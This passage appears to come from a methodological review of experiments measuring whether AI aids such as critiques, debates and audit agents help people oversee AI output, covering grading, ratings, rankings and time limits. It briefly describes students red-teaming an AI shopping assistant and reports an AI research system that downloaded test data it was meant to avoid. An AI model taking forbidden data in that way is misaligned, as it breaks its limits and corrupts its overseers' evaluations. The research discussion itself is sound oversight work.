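McAleese and colleagues showed reviewers two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one of which passed its tests, along with a critique of each. Reviewers had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly.

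A critic's false alarms can explain such a pattern. Suppose a critic identifies the bug in 80% of faulty programs but also invents one in 60% of correct programs, and otherwise reports nothing. A reviewer who copies its reports will find 80% of the bugs. If the same reviewer has to choose between a faulty and a correct program, cannot tell real bugs from invented ones, and guesses when both or neither have a reported bug, then

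accuracy = 50% + (80% − 60%)/2 = 60%

The critic looks excellent if researchers measure only recall, and nearly useless in a forced choice. Measuring precision as well would resolve the disagreement.

McAleese and colleagues offer a different explanation. To find pairs that were hard enough, they had to generate many solutions to very difficult problems, and a single critique rarely caught the bugs in those solutions. The choice task also gave reviewers less time and fewer tools than the writing task. These results are a reason to test critics in both formats on the same material, but they don't show that the format caused the difference.

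More recent evidence comes from AI models acting as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model write its own answer to a coding or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike in a two-option debate, neither model had to defend an assigned answer, and the judge was not guaranteed to see a correct one.

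Adding the critic improved judgements for three of five combinations of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Their false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no difference for the other two, in which it was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate. Human judges may check a critic's claims more or less carefully than these models did.

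### Audits of AI systems and their work

In studies from 2026, people audited longer pieces of AI work or searched for failures themselves. For *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a research paper about a project that AI agents had carried out. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors. Four had the paper and the code, while the other four also had the project's records and an AI agent that could search them and answer questions.

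Reviewers with the agent reported 33 findings, 14 of which matched a planted error. Reviewers without it reported 21, one of which matched. The difference is large, but each group had only four people. Even if every reviewer with the agent beat every reviewer without it, a permutation test could not give a p-value below 2/70, or about 0.03.

The comparison also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the agent, because some planted errors may have contradicted only the project's records, which one group didn't have. A fairer comparison would give both groups the records and only one group the agent.

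The share of findings that matched a planted error (42% with the agent and 5% without) may understate precision, because a finding that matches no planted error may still be real. For example, an audit agent had discovered that the research system downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, an error nobody had planted. To measure precision, researchers would also have to check the other 39 findings.

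People can also correct the agent. One reviewer challenged the agent's claim of a numerical error by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim. A score that counts only planted errors doesn't measure whether people prevent false alarms like this one.

#### Searching for failures

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail, for example by getting it to recommend something dangerous or invent a product's features. Each student had 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested messages to send, identified possible failures and drafted reports. Half of the students used the tools first.

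The average success rate per message was 4.0% without the tools and 14.2% with them. The totals were 11 of 248 messages and 51 of 310. Thirty students did better with the tools and six did worse. The other 35 caused no failures in either condition, so the task was too hard or too short to show whether the tools helped them.

Recall can't be calculated here because nobody knows how many ways the assistant can fail. The 51 successful attacks could have exposed 51 different problems or the same few problems many times. Students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack with the tools, compared with 2.5 without them. Four professionals who evaluate AI systems told Park and colleagues in interviews that they wanted to know what an audit had covered as well as which failures it had found.

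The tools also turned parts of an open-ended task into a choice. Students could send one of three suggested messages as written, and they often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with few changes. This can affect scoring because whether a message caused a failure is partly a matter of opinion. If auditors decide that themselves, an AI detector that exaggerates problems can raise their apparent success rate, so the decision should be made by someone who doesn't know which condition a conversation came from.

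### Checking answers by online research

Finding a flaw in a long answer often means checking its claims one by one, as the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment did with GPT-4's answers. One question was which of two sentences in the constructed language Lojban better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 translated each part of both sentences and concluded that one was about crying and the other about screaming.

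Half of the freelancers received AI-written suggestions, such as looking up the exact meaning of the two Lojban verbs. These suggestions may have been too weak to improve accuracy. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those with suggestions did slightly worse (72% correct, compared with 74%). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer.

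This research made people more confident even in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any claim in the answer. In the Lojban example, both sentences begin with the same words for "At the funeral, I", so checking that part of the translation can't help people decide which sentence is better.

Some gain in confidence is reasonable even if a person checks only part of an answer. Suppose correct answers contain six true claims, while wrong answers contain five true claims and one false one. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer checks three claims at random and finds that all are true. That always happens with a correct answer and half of the time with a wrong one, so their confidence should rise to

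0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 86%

But the other half of the time, someone checking a wrong answer will find the false claim and reject the answer. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 43%. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they either gave the evidence too much weight or found online sources that supported GPT-4's mistakes. Their confidence did rise less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

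Participants did open-ended research but responded by setting a probability on a slider between two answers. The slider could not show whether someone had missed a false claim or had found it and thought it unimportant. The first problem needs better research tools, and the second perhaps needs better instructions about how to weigh evidence. Asking participants to list the claims they believed to be false would have distinguished the two problems.

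The ten people who had no AI help matched the average score of the main groups, who had AI answers to check. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main groups. With scores varying this widely, ten people are too few to establish that the AI's answers added nothing.

### How grading affects the result

Someone has to decide whether a written answer is right or a reported flaw is real, and this decision can change the measured gain. Let p be the share of answers that are actually right, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Then

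score = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the grader accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong answers in both conditions, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (s − f). When s is 1 and f is 1/k, this is the know-or-guess formula for k options. A grader who accepts all correct answers and half of wrong ones therefore shrinks the gain as much as a two-option format does.

The table shows how grading could change the result of an experiment on written answers.

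| True effect of the aid | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score without the aid | Score with the aid | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 40% right | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 20% → 40% right | 95% | 25% | 39% | 53% | 14 points |
| 20% → 40% right | 95% | 85% | 87% | 89% | 2 points |
| None (20% right) | 95% | 25% without the aid, 40% with it | 39% | 51% | 12 points |

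Lenient grading hides almost all of a large benefit in the third row and creates an apparent one in the last row, where the aid makes wrong answers sound more convincing. The last case is a realistic danger when AI helps people write, since fluent, detailed answers can look better than they are.

#### Blind graders and agreement

Graders should not know who had the aid, and they should not grade their own work. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers typically rated their own critiques more highly than independent reviewers did. But hiding the author's name may not be enough if the style reveals who wrote the work. In the same study's training data, for example, model critiques were about two and a half times as long as human ones.

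Graders agree most when they look for a specific flaw. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. In Tufano and colleagues' study, two graders recorded how many issues the developer had reported and which planted ones were among them, and they disagreed on only 3 of 72 reviews. The two outsiders who rated severity agreed much less, with a weighted kappa of 0.315 (a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for ratings that are close).

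Recall of planted flaws is therefore easier to measure reliably than precision or severity. Researchers may report only recall for this reason, but doing so favours aids that produce long lists. To learn whether those lists help, researchers should spend much of their grading effort on reports that match no planted flaw.

#### Rubrics and partial credit

A rubric sets out in advance what a grader should accept, and its treatment of partial answers can reverse a result. Suppose unaided reviewers fully explain 4 of 10 bugs and, for another 3, point to the right line of code without saying what is wrong. Aided reviewers fully explain 6 and give no partial answers. If partial answers earn nothing, the aid raises the score from 4 to 6. If they earn half a point each, it raises the score from 5.5 to 6, and if they earn full credit, it lowers the score from 7 to 6.

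The right scoring rule depends on how the report will be used. Pointing to the right line may be enough if an expert programmer will investigate it, but not if a manager has to decide whether to release the software. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours their aid.

#### AI models as graders

AI models can grade thousands of free responses cheaply, but they can also be lenient. *PRISM* (2026) compares AI systems with human peer reviewers of research papers. One system, Reviewer2, found 64% of a pooled list of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews, and only about 3.6% of the flaws it reported were judged invalid. However, the verification step tended to accept doubtful flaws, especially generic ones, such as that a paper needs more experiments, which are easy to produce and hard to disprove. The true share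 of invalid flaws could therefore be higher.

Reviewer2 had the highest recall under all three judge models tested, but the ranking of reviewers on how well they put critical flaws first depended on the judge model. Elasky and colleagues also cite research showing that model judges tend to favour longer answers and their own writing. Both tendencies could inflate the measured benefit of an AI aid that makes people's answers longer and more like a model's. A sensible check is to have human graders mark a sample from each condition, without knowing which condition each answer came from, and see whether the model is more lenient with one condition.

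### Decisions and content creation

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the results, human-AI combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the human and the AI alone, with losses on decision tasks and gains on content creation. At first glance, this seems to show that AI help works better with free response.

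In decision tasks, participants usually pick from fixed options, and researchers mark their choices against a known answer. In creation tasks, participants write or design something, and graders often judge its quality. The difference in results between the two could therefore come from the kind of work, the response format or the scoring. Averaging over many experiments doesn't separate these causes if they nearly always occur together.

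Losses here are relative to the better of the human and the AI working alone. Human-AI combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, and better than either alone when the human was better. Decision tasks would therefore show larger losses if they more often involved an AI that was better than people. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 didn't show the overall loss, so it may not apply to newer systems.

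Separating the effect of the task from the effect of the response format would require experiments that vary the format while keeping the task the same. With and without AI help, people could diagnose patients by choosing from a list or by typing a diagnosis, as in the medical-school comparisons. They could also write a headline or choose one from several. If AI help improved typed diagnoses but not chosen ones, the format would matter. If it improved headlines in both formats and diagnoses in neither, the task would be the better explanation.

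## Ratings and rankings of usefulness

In studies of oversight aids, people judge either an AI system's answers or the aids themselves by rating one or choosing the better of two. Graders use the same formats for headlines and essays because these usually have no answer key.

### Rating answers and rating aids

Suppose people rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an AI system's answers are to be correct. The table gives invented average ratings.

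| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an aid | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| With an aid that exposes errors | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| With an aid that only makes people more trusting | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The gap measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and only the aid that exposes errors widens it. If researchers asked people how helpful each aid was, they might rate both the same.

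Asking for several ratings of each answer doesn't always provide more information. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged chatbot answers on separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, but often conflated them. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and accepted well-written wrong answers.

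### What a rating scale can express

Ratings can show that people think every aid is poor, for example if they rate all three aids in a study 2 out of 7. But people use scales differently. One reviewer might rate three critiques 5, 6 and 7, while another rates them 1, 2 and 3 but agrees about their order. If everyone rates every aid, researchers can adjust for this by comparing each rating with that person's average. If each person rates only one aid, these differences add random error to the comparison.

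Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list other problems with rating scales. People may favour one part of the scale or want a mark between two points. They also change their minds. When workers rated how positive or negative 180 words and phrases were and later rated them again, 37% of the ratings changed.

People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) measured opinions of an AI tutor with nine statements, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent". All nine were favourable to the tutor or the practice session, so someone who agreed with everything would have given top marks. Researchers can reduce this problem by including unfavourable statements, such as "The explanations confused me".

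### Rankings and the Bradley-Terry model

A ranking avoids differences in how participants use a rating scale because it records only the order of the aids. However, one aid has to come first even if all of them are useless.

Ranking many aids at once is difficult, so researchers often show people two at a time and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a scale. It gives each aid i a score sᵢ such that

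probability that people prefer aid i to aid j = 1/(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If two aids have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being ranked above the other. Only the differences between scores affect these chances, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. Researchers therefore usually set one score to zero.

Suppose people prefer a critique to a debate 75% of the time, a debate to an explanation 75% of the time, and a critique to an explanation 90% of the time. These choices fit the model exactly:

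| Aid | Bradley-Terry score | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with the aid | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 2.20 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Debate | 1.10 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Explanation | 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

People can clearly rank three aids even if none of them helps, and collecting more choices would only make the ranking more certain. They might prefer a critique, for example, because it is short. Adding "no aid" as a fourth option would show whether people would rather have each aid than nothing, but not whether the aid made them more accurate.

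The model also assumes that one scale can describe people's preferences. If people preferred the critique to the debate, the debate to the explanation, and the explanation to the critique, each two-thirds of the time, all three aids would get the same score, and the model would wrongly predict even odds for every pair.

### Ties and order effects

People who must choose between two aids that seem equal to them have to pick one arbitrarily. Allowing ties avoids this, but researchers must then decide how to count them. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), for example, people compared a human's comments on ableist language with an AI system's. They preferred the AI's comments by 43.9% to 23.4%, and 32.7% had no preference. Excluding the ties would raise the AI's share to 65%, which would make the preference seem much broader. When people judged the comments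 sentence by sentence, they rated the two about equally.

The Davidson extension of the Bradley-Terry model includes ties. If πᵢ = e^(sᵢ), then

probability of a tie = ν√(πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

where ν reflects how readily people declare ties. With ν = 1, a tie has a probability of 33% when the aids have equal scores and 23% when people who do choose prefer one of them nine times in ten.

Ties also affect how often people seem to agree. *MindTailor* (2026) cites earlier research in which two people gave the same verdict about 63% of the time when ties counted and 81% when the researchers left them out. Some of this rise occurs because two people are more likely to agree by chance when there are two possible verdicts than when there are three.

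The order in which people see the options can also change their choice. Suppose a critique and a debate are equally good, but people choose whichever they see first 60% of the time. If the critique always comes first, its Bradley-Terry score will be 0.41 higher than the debate's. Showing each aid first in half of the comparisons removes this advantage. Studies that use models in place of human judges need the same precaution. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a model judged 30 pairs of texts again with the order within each pair swapped. Its verdict stayed the same for 77% of pairs on how well the text followed instructions and 83% on the quality of the writing.

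Some preferences are too weak to last even a few days. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated the task three days later. If they had originally called an answer much better, they preferred it again 74% of the time. For answers they had called slightly better, the rate was only 59% (17 of 29), which is consistent with chance.

### Chance levels for rankings

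Researchers can compare people's rankings of AI answers with a correct ranking. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, and the chance level depends on how researchers score the rankings.

| Score for ranking four answers | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|
| Whole order correct | 4.2% (1 in 24) | 100% |
| Best answer placed first | 25% | 100% |
| Pairs in the correct order | 50% | 100% |
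| Rank correlation | 0 | 1 |
| One divided by the best answer's rank | 0.52 | 1 |

An aid could help people put the best answer first without improving how they rank the rest, or help them sort the worst answers without helping them find the best.

Random orders have an average rank correlation of zero with the correct order, but with four items, one in six has a correlation of at least 0.8. A single person's ranking of four answers, or a study's ranking of four aids, is therefore weak evidence even if it nearly matches the correct order.

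The agreement expected by chance isn't always zero. Kendall's W measures how well several people's rankings agree, from 0 to 1. Its expected value for m people who rank at random is 1/m, or 0.2 for five people.

### Which format gives more consistent results

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared rating scales with best-worst scaling, in which people see several items and pick the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices show which item people rank higher in five of the six possible pairs. An item's score is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

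Workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases were, using both ratings and best-worst scaling. To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the responses in half, calculated scores from each half, and correlated the two sets of rankings. With the same number of responses, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many responses to reach 0.95.

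The difference was much larger for difficult items. For 83 positive phrases that contained a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 using best-worst scaling and 0.17 using ratings. This may matter for oversight aids, which are harder to judge than single words.

Pairwise choices had a similar advantage when Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had experts judge 150 Chinese paintings. The same experts judged the same paintings in both formats. Agreement between experts (Kendall's W) was 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for ratings. With five experts per painting, these figures correspond to average correlations between two experts of roughly 0.74 and 0.62. Each expert made 612 comparisons and 50 ratings for each quality they judged, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

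The pairwise scores had no natural units, so Zhao and colleagues took the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used them as reference points to place the rest on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers could do the same for oversight aids, using pairwise choices to rank the aids and ratings to estimate how useful they are.

#### When ratings and choices disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of AI answers. They converted the ratings into choices, counting equal ratings as a tie. The converted ratings matched the pairwise choices for only 40.6% of pairs. About 33% would have matched by chance, given how often each outcome occurred, so Cohen's kappa was only about 0.11.

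Most of the disagreement between the two formats involved ties. For 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and for 14% they produced opposite winners. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. People using the same format also disagreed with one another, so the change of format did not cause all of the disagreement.

The response format also affected a comparison between two ways of improving an AI model. Bansal and colleagues trained one automatic scorer on ratings and another on pairwise choices. They used each scorer to pick the best of 64 generated answers to each question, then had people compare the selected answers with those of a reference model.

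| How people judged the answers | Gain in win rate from the scorer trained on ratings | Gain from the scorer trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Someone who used pairwise choices would conclude that training on choices works about twice as well, while someone who used ratings would see almost no difference. The 0.7-point lead in the second row is too small to show a real reversal, but the response format could still determine which method a developer adopts.

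### Whether rated usefulness predicts performance

In the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants caught more of the AI's errors when it showed them similar plates than when it listed ingredients. Yet 68% of participants called the AI that listed ingredients more helpful, 65% trusted it more, and 63% preferred it. Someone relying only on these opinions would choose the explanation with which participants missed more errors.

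Even the strength of this opinion depended on the response format. On a five-point scale, participants rated the ingredient lists 3.92 for helpfulness on average and the similar plates 3.65, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.06). When the same participants chose directly between the two, their preference was clearly significant (p = 0.006).

People were better at judging whether explanations helped at all. They rated the AI as more helpful with explanations than without (3.78 versus 3.26), and they were also more accurate overall when they had explanations. People may therefore recognize that an aid helps but still rate the less useful of two aids higher.

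Hase and Bansal asked students to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why a model "thought what it did". The table compares these ratings with the change, in percentage points, in how accurately students predicted the model's output. The models classified either film reviews or people's incomes, using tabular data for the incomes.

| Explanation method | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change | Incomes: rating | Incomes: change |
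|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

LIME got the highest rating for both reviews and incomes but produced a significant gain only for incomes. The rank correlation between ratings and gains is 0.4 for reviews and 0.3 for incomes. With only five methods, random rankings would often correlate this strongly.

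Hase and Bansal also tested whether individual students did better on questions for which they rated the explanation more highly, and found no evidence that they did. For reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5 ran from a 2.9-point fall to a 5.2-point rise. The interval for incomes was similar. These results don't rule out a useful relationship, because a gain of 5 points per step would add up to a large difference across the scale.

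#### Empty explanations

A stronger test is to give people explanations that contain no information. Shymanski and colleagues did this with 189 people who were learning when Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. For someone who should wait until 70, an empty explanation was that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". An informative one was that the person would live a long time and should claim later to increase their monthly payments.

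Participants practised with one kind of explanation or none, then took a test without help. Their answers were off by an average of 2.5 years after informative explanations, 3.1 after empty ones and 2.9 after none. The difference between informative and empty explanations was significant, but those two groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

Participants with smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32 between error and rating). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people judged the explanations by how well they themselves had done. The correlation could also arise because some people learned more from the same explanation. Either way, the ratings don't help researchers choose between aids if people who receive a useless aid rate it just as highly.

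The same team found a similar pattern with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). People scored higher on a test after informative explanations than after empty ones, but their ratings did not differ significantly. This evidence is weaker because the researchers analyzed only 208 of 371 test attempts, excluding those that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes.

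#### Newer studies of AI advice

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Those who saw written explanations rated them 3.8 or 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the type, while those who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty gave a rating of 3.3. But explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts.

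The ratings may still have been right, because the explanations may have saved people time, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. People could also open documents containing the evidence, and 83% of those without written explanations opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with them. Reading less of the evidence is also a risk for oversight, because people may miss errors in other tasks.

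In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an AI's prediction raised participants' accuracy on visual puzzles from 25% to between 54% and 61%. Participants found the AI's stated probabilities clearer than its explanations, but there was no statistical evidence that either improved accuracy beyond the prediction alone.

Ratings and performance sometimes agree. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, tested written directions to hidden treasure on 24 maps. A computer model sorted the directions into good, medium and bad. One group of people rated them in the same order. Another group found shorter routes with better directions, by about 3.7 moves for each step up in quality, although the benefit varied between maps.

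The raters in this study could see the map, so they could check whether the directions led to the treasure. People who rate an explanation of an AI system's answer usually can't check it so easily. This difference may be why the ratings worked better here than in the studies of empty explanations.

People can also notice their own improvement. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), accuracy was 62% when an AI assistant adapted its help to a model of the user, 55% when it adapted at random and 51% when it deliberately adapted in the wrong way. Participants rated their own performance highest in the first condition. These studies suggest that ratings are sometimes informative, but that researchers can't know when without also measuring performance.

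### The case for asking people's opinions

An aid can't help people who refuse to use it. If an aid has no effect when people ignore it, then

average gain in practice = share of cases in which people use the aid × gain when they use it

Suppose reading a debate raises accuracy by 10 points, but people read it only 30% of the time because they find it tiring. Suppose also that reading a short critique raises accuracy by 5 points, and people read it 90% of the time. The average gain is then 3 points for the debate and 4.5 for the critique. A study that made everyone read both would find a larger gain from the debate.

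*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) argues for measuring people's experience of an AI system that guides group discussions. Participants preferred a version that addressed the whole group to one that addressed individuals on seven of eight questions, with the largest difference in how much the AI felt like a collaborator. The eighth question, whether the AI raised useful alternatives or counterarguments, showed no significant difference and is probably the most important one for oversight. An overall rating could therefore favour an aid because it is pleasant to work with.

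Some evidence suggests that trust predicts use. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI more also reported using its explanations more often (r = 0.26). But they used the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29), so an aid that gains people's trust might also make them less careful. Researchers can measure use more directly by making an aid optional and recording how often people open it.

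Opinions are harder to replace when a question has no answer key. If people are judging whether a summary is fair or an AI system's advice is considerate, researchers can't score their judgements as right or wrong. But researchers can check whether people agree with one another, and whether an aid helps people notice planted flaws.

A model judge may not be a good substitute for people on these questions. In the study of creative writing, the model and human reviewers chose the same side for 63% of pairs when judging whether a text followed its instructions, but for only 40% when judging overall quality. The weighted kappa for overall quality was 0.08, barely better than chance.

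## Studies that limit the time people have

Many oversight studies give people very little time. Their deadlines range from 45 seconds to skim a story to half an hour to write an essay. People usually judge more accurately when they take longer, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. An aid such as a debate or a critique supplies evidence but takes time to read, so a deadline can make the same aid look much more or much less useful than it would with no time limit.

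### One aid at five deadlines

Suppose people answer two-option questions about a long document. Without any evidence they score 50%, and by searching the document they can eventually reach 90%. Every four minutes of searching halves the distance to 90%, so after t minutes

accuracy without the aid = 90% − 40% × 2^(−t/4)

The aid is a critique that takes two minutes to read and brings people straight to 80%. They spend any remaining time searching the document, so

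accuracy with the aid = 90% − 10% × 2^(−(t − 2)/4)

People who run out of time before they finish the critique have to guess.

| Time limit | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with the aid | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 56% | 50% | −6 points |
| 2 minutes | 62% | 80% | 18 points |
| 4 minutes | 70% | 83% | 13 points |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

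People given one minute do worse with the critique because they read it instead of searching the document. At two minutes, the critique appears very useful, largely because people without it have barely begun to search. At 30 minutes, people find whatever relevant information the document contains, with or without the critique.

A deadline can also reverse the ranking of two aids. Suppose people score 70% after spending one minute reading a critique and 85% after spending five minutes reading a debate, and any time left over raises their scores further. With a four-minute limit, they would score 78% with the critique and 50% with the unfinished debate. With an eight-minute limit, they would score 84% with the critique and 87% with the debate. Real people can limit the harm by skimming or skipping an aid, but they have to read some of it to learn whether it is worth reading.

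Accuracy alone also doesn't show how much time an aid saves. In the table, people reach 80% accuracy after two minutes with the critique and after eight minutes without it. If they stopped as soon as they were 80% sure, both groups would be equally accurate, and a researcher who had not recorded the time would conclude that the critique was useless.

### Scoring people who run out of time

Examiners distinguish power tests, which give people enough time to attempt every question, from speeded tests, in which scores depend partly on how fast people work. Researchers who set a tight deadline have to decide what to do with unfinished questions. Pang et al. and Parrish et al. both counted them as wrong.

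How a study scores unanswered questions can affect its results as much as the aid does. Suppose people without an aid answer 98% of the questions in time and get 65% of those right, while people with the aid answer 90% in time and get 72% of those right. The aid raises accuracy by 7 points among answered questions, but by only about 1 point if unanswered questions count as wrong. The better rule depends on what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. If the AI system's output goes ahead unless somebody objects, an unfinished review of a wrong answer is a missed error.

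Speeded tests can also look more reliable than they are. Researchers often estimate reliability by comparing people's scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. If the questions are easy, someone who reaches 40 of them scores 20 on each half, and someone who reaches 60 scores 30. The halves agree almost perfectly, even if both people would work at a different speed the next day.

### Deadlines that belong to the job

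Doctors in emergency departments have little time even outside experiments. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support with 35 clinicians, who watched 12 simulated cases of injured patients. As a voice reported the findings, the clinicians decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support for some cases, an AI summary of the findings for others, and the summary followed by a recommendation for the rest. The recommendations were right three-quarters of the time.

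The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with summaries and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Summaries alone produced no significant improvement. Clinicians took about the same amount of time in every condition.

However, in 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. The recommendations probably don't explain the whole benefit either. When clinicians had a recommendation coming, the answers they chose before it appeared and never changed were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for answers from the same stage when clinicians had only summaries. Some of this gap exists because clinicians corrected a few wrong answers after seeing the recommendation, which removed those answers from the unchanged group, but that happened in only 16 decisions. Chance may account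 for some of the rest.

When a deadline is part of the job, an aid that arrives too late or takes too long to read has a real defect. In reading-comprehension studies, the deadline is meant to imitate questions that people could not answer however long they had. A supervisor facing such a question might have all day to read a debate, so counting reading time against the participants' deadline makes the aid look worse than it is. Researchers could avoid this by stopping the clock while people read the aid. They could also hide the story altogether, as Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues did.

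### Ninety seconds with a story

Parrish and colleagues recruited 194 crowdworkers for their single-turn debate study. Workers could read the question and its two answers for as long as they liked, then started a 90-second timer, which revealed the story and any snippets or arguments. When the timer ran out, everything but the question disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer. The researchers say the deadline made the study more artificial than they wanted.

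The table gives accuracy only for questions with a distractor that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers, which were about half of the total. The times cover all questions.

| What workers saw | Accuracy | Median time used |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 69 seconds |
| Story and snippets | 73.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 57 seconds |

Snippets helped twice, by raising accuracy and by saving about 15 seconds. Adding arguments improved neither.

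Workers may not have read the arguments properly. The typical worker finished in under a minute, but the space limits allowed up to about 370 words of arguments and snippets per question. Reading that much takes roughly 90 seconds at a normal speed, which would leave no time for the story. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

The payment also encouraged people to hurry. Workers earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a right answer. A worker who spent 30 seconds on each question and 60 seconds on the story, and was right 65% of the time, would earn $16.40 an hour. Spending another 30 seconds on the story would raise this to only $16.50, even if it guaranteed the right answer. A longer deadline might change little, because workers had almost no reason to use the extra time.

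Parrish and colleagues tried other deadlines with a smaller group of pilot judges and found that 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy. But a typical story takes around 20 minutes to read, so a judge reading at normal speed would get through only about 5% of it in 60 seconds and 10% in 120 seconds. The pilot also used the 60-second limit in its early rounds and the 120-second limit only in its last, when the judges had more practice. It therefore can't show whether arguments become useful once people have time to check them, or whether snippets lose their value once people can find the evidence themselves. Deadlines of 2, 10 and 30 minutes would be a better test.

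### Questions that hurried readers got wrong

Pang and colleagues selected QuALITY's hard subset by showing each question to five people, who had 40 seconds to search the story and 5 more to answer. A question counted as hard if at least three of the five failed.

A question can be hard in this sense simply because it takes a long time to answer. Pang and colleagues found that the majority answer of three unhurried readers was right for 89% of the hard questions and 97% of the others. Most hard questions therefore require patient reading but are not difficult to judge. An aid may do well on them by saving people time, which is little evidence of whether it would help with questions that patient readers also get wrong.

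The selection also distorts any comparison with the original hurried readers. A question counted as hard only if at least three of its five hurried readers got it wrong, so those readers averaged at most 40% on each hard question, and some of them were just unlucky. Across all questions, hurried readers were right 48.2% of the time. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every question was equally difficult and each reader had a 48.2% chance of answering it correctly. At least three of the five would then fail on 53% of the questions by luck alone, which is close to the actual share of hard questions. The original readers would average 31% on the questions selected this way, but new readers with the same deadline would average 48%. A researcher who gave the new readers a useless aid and compared them with the original readers would measure a gain of 17 points.

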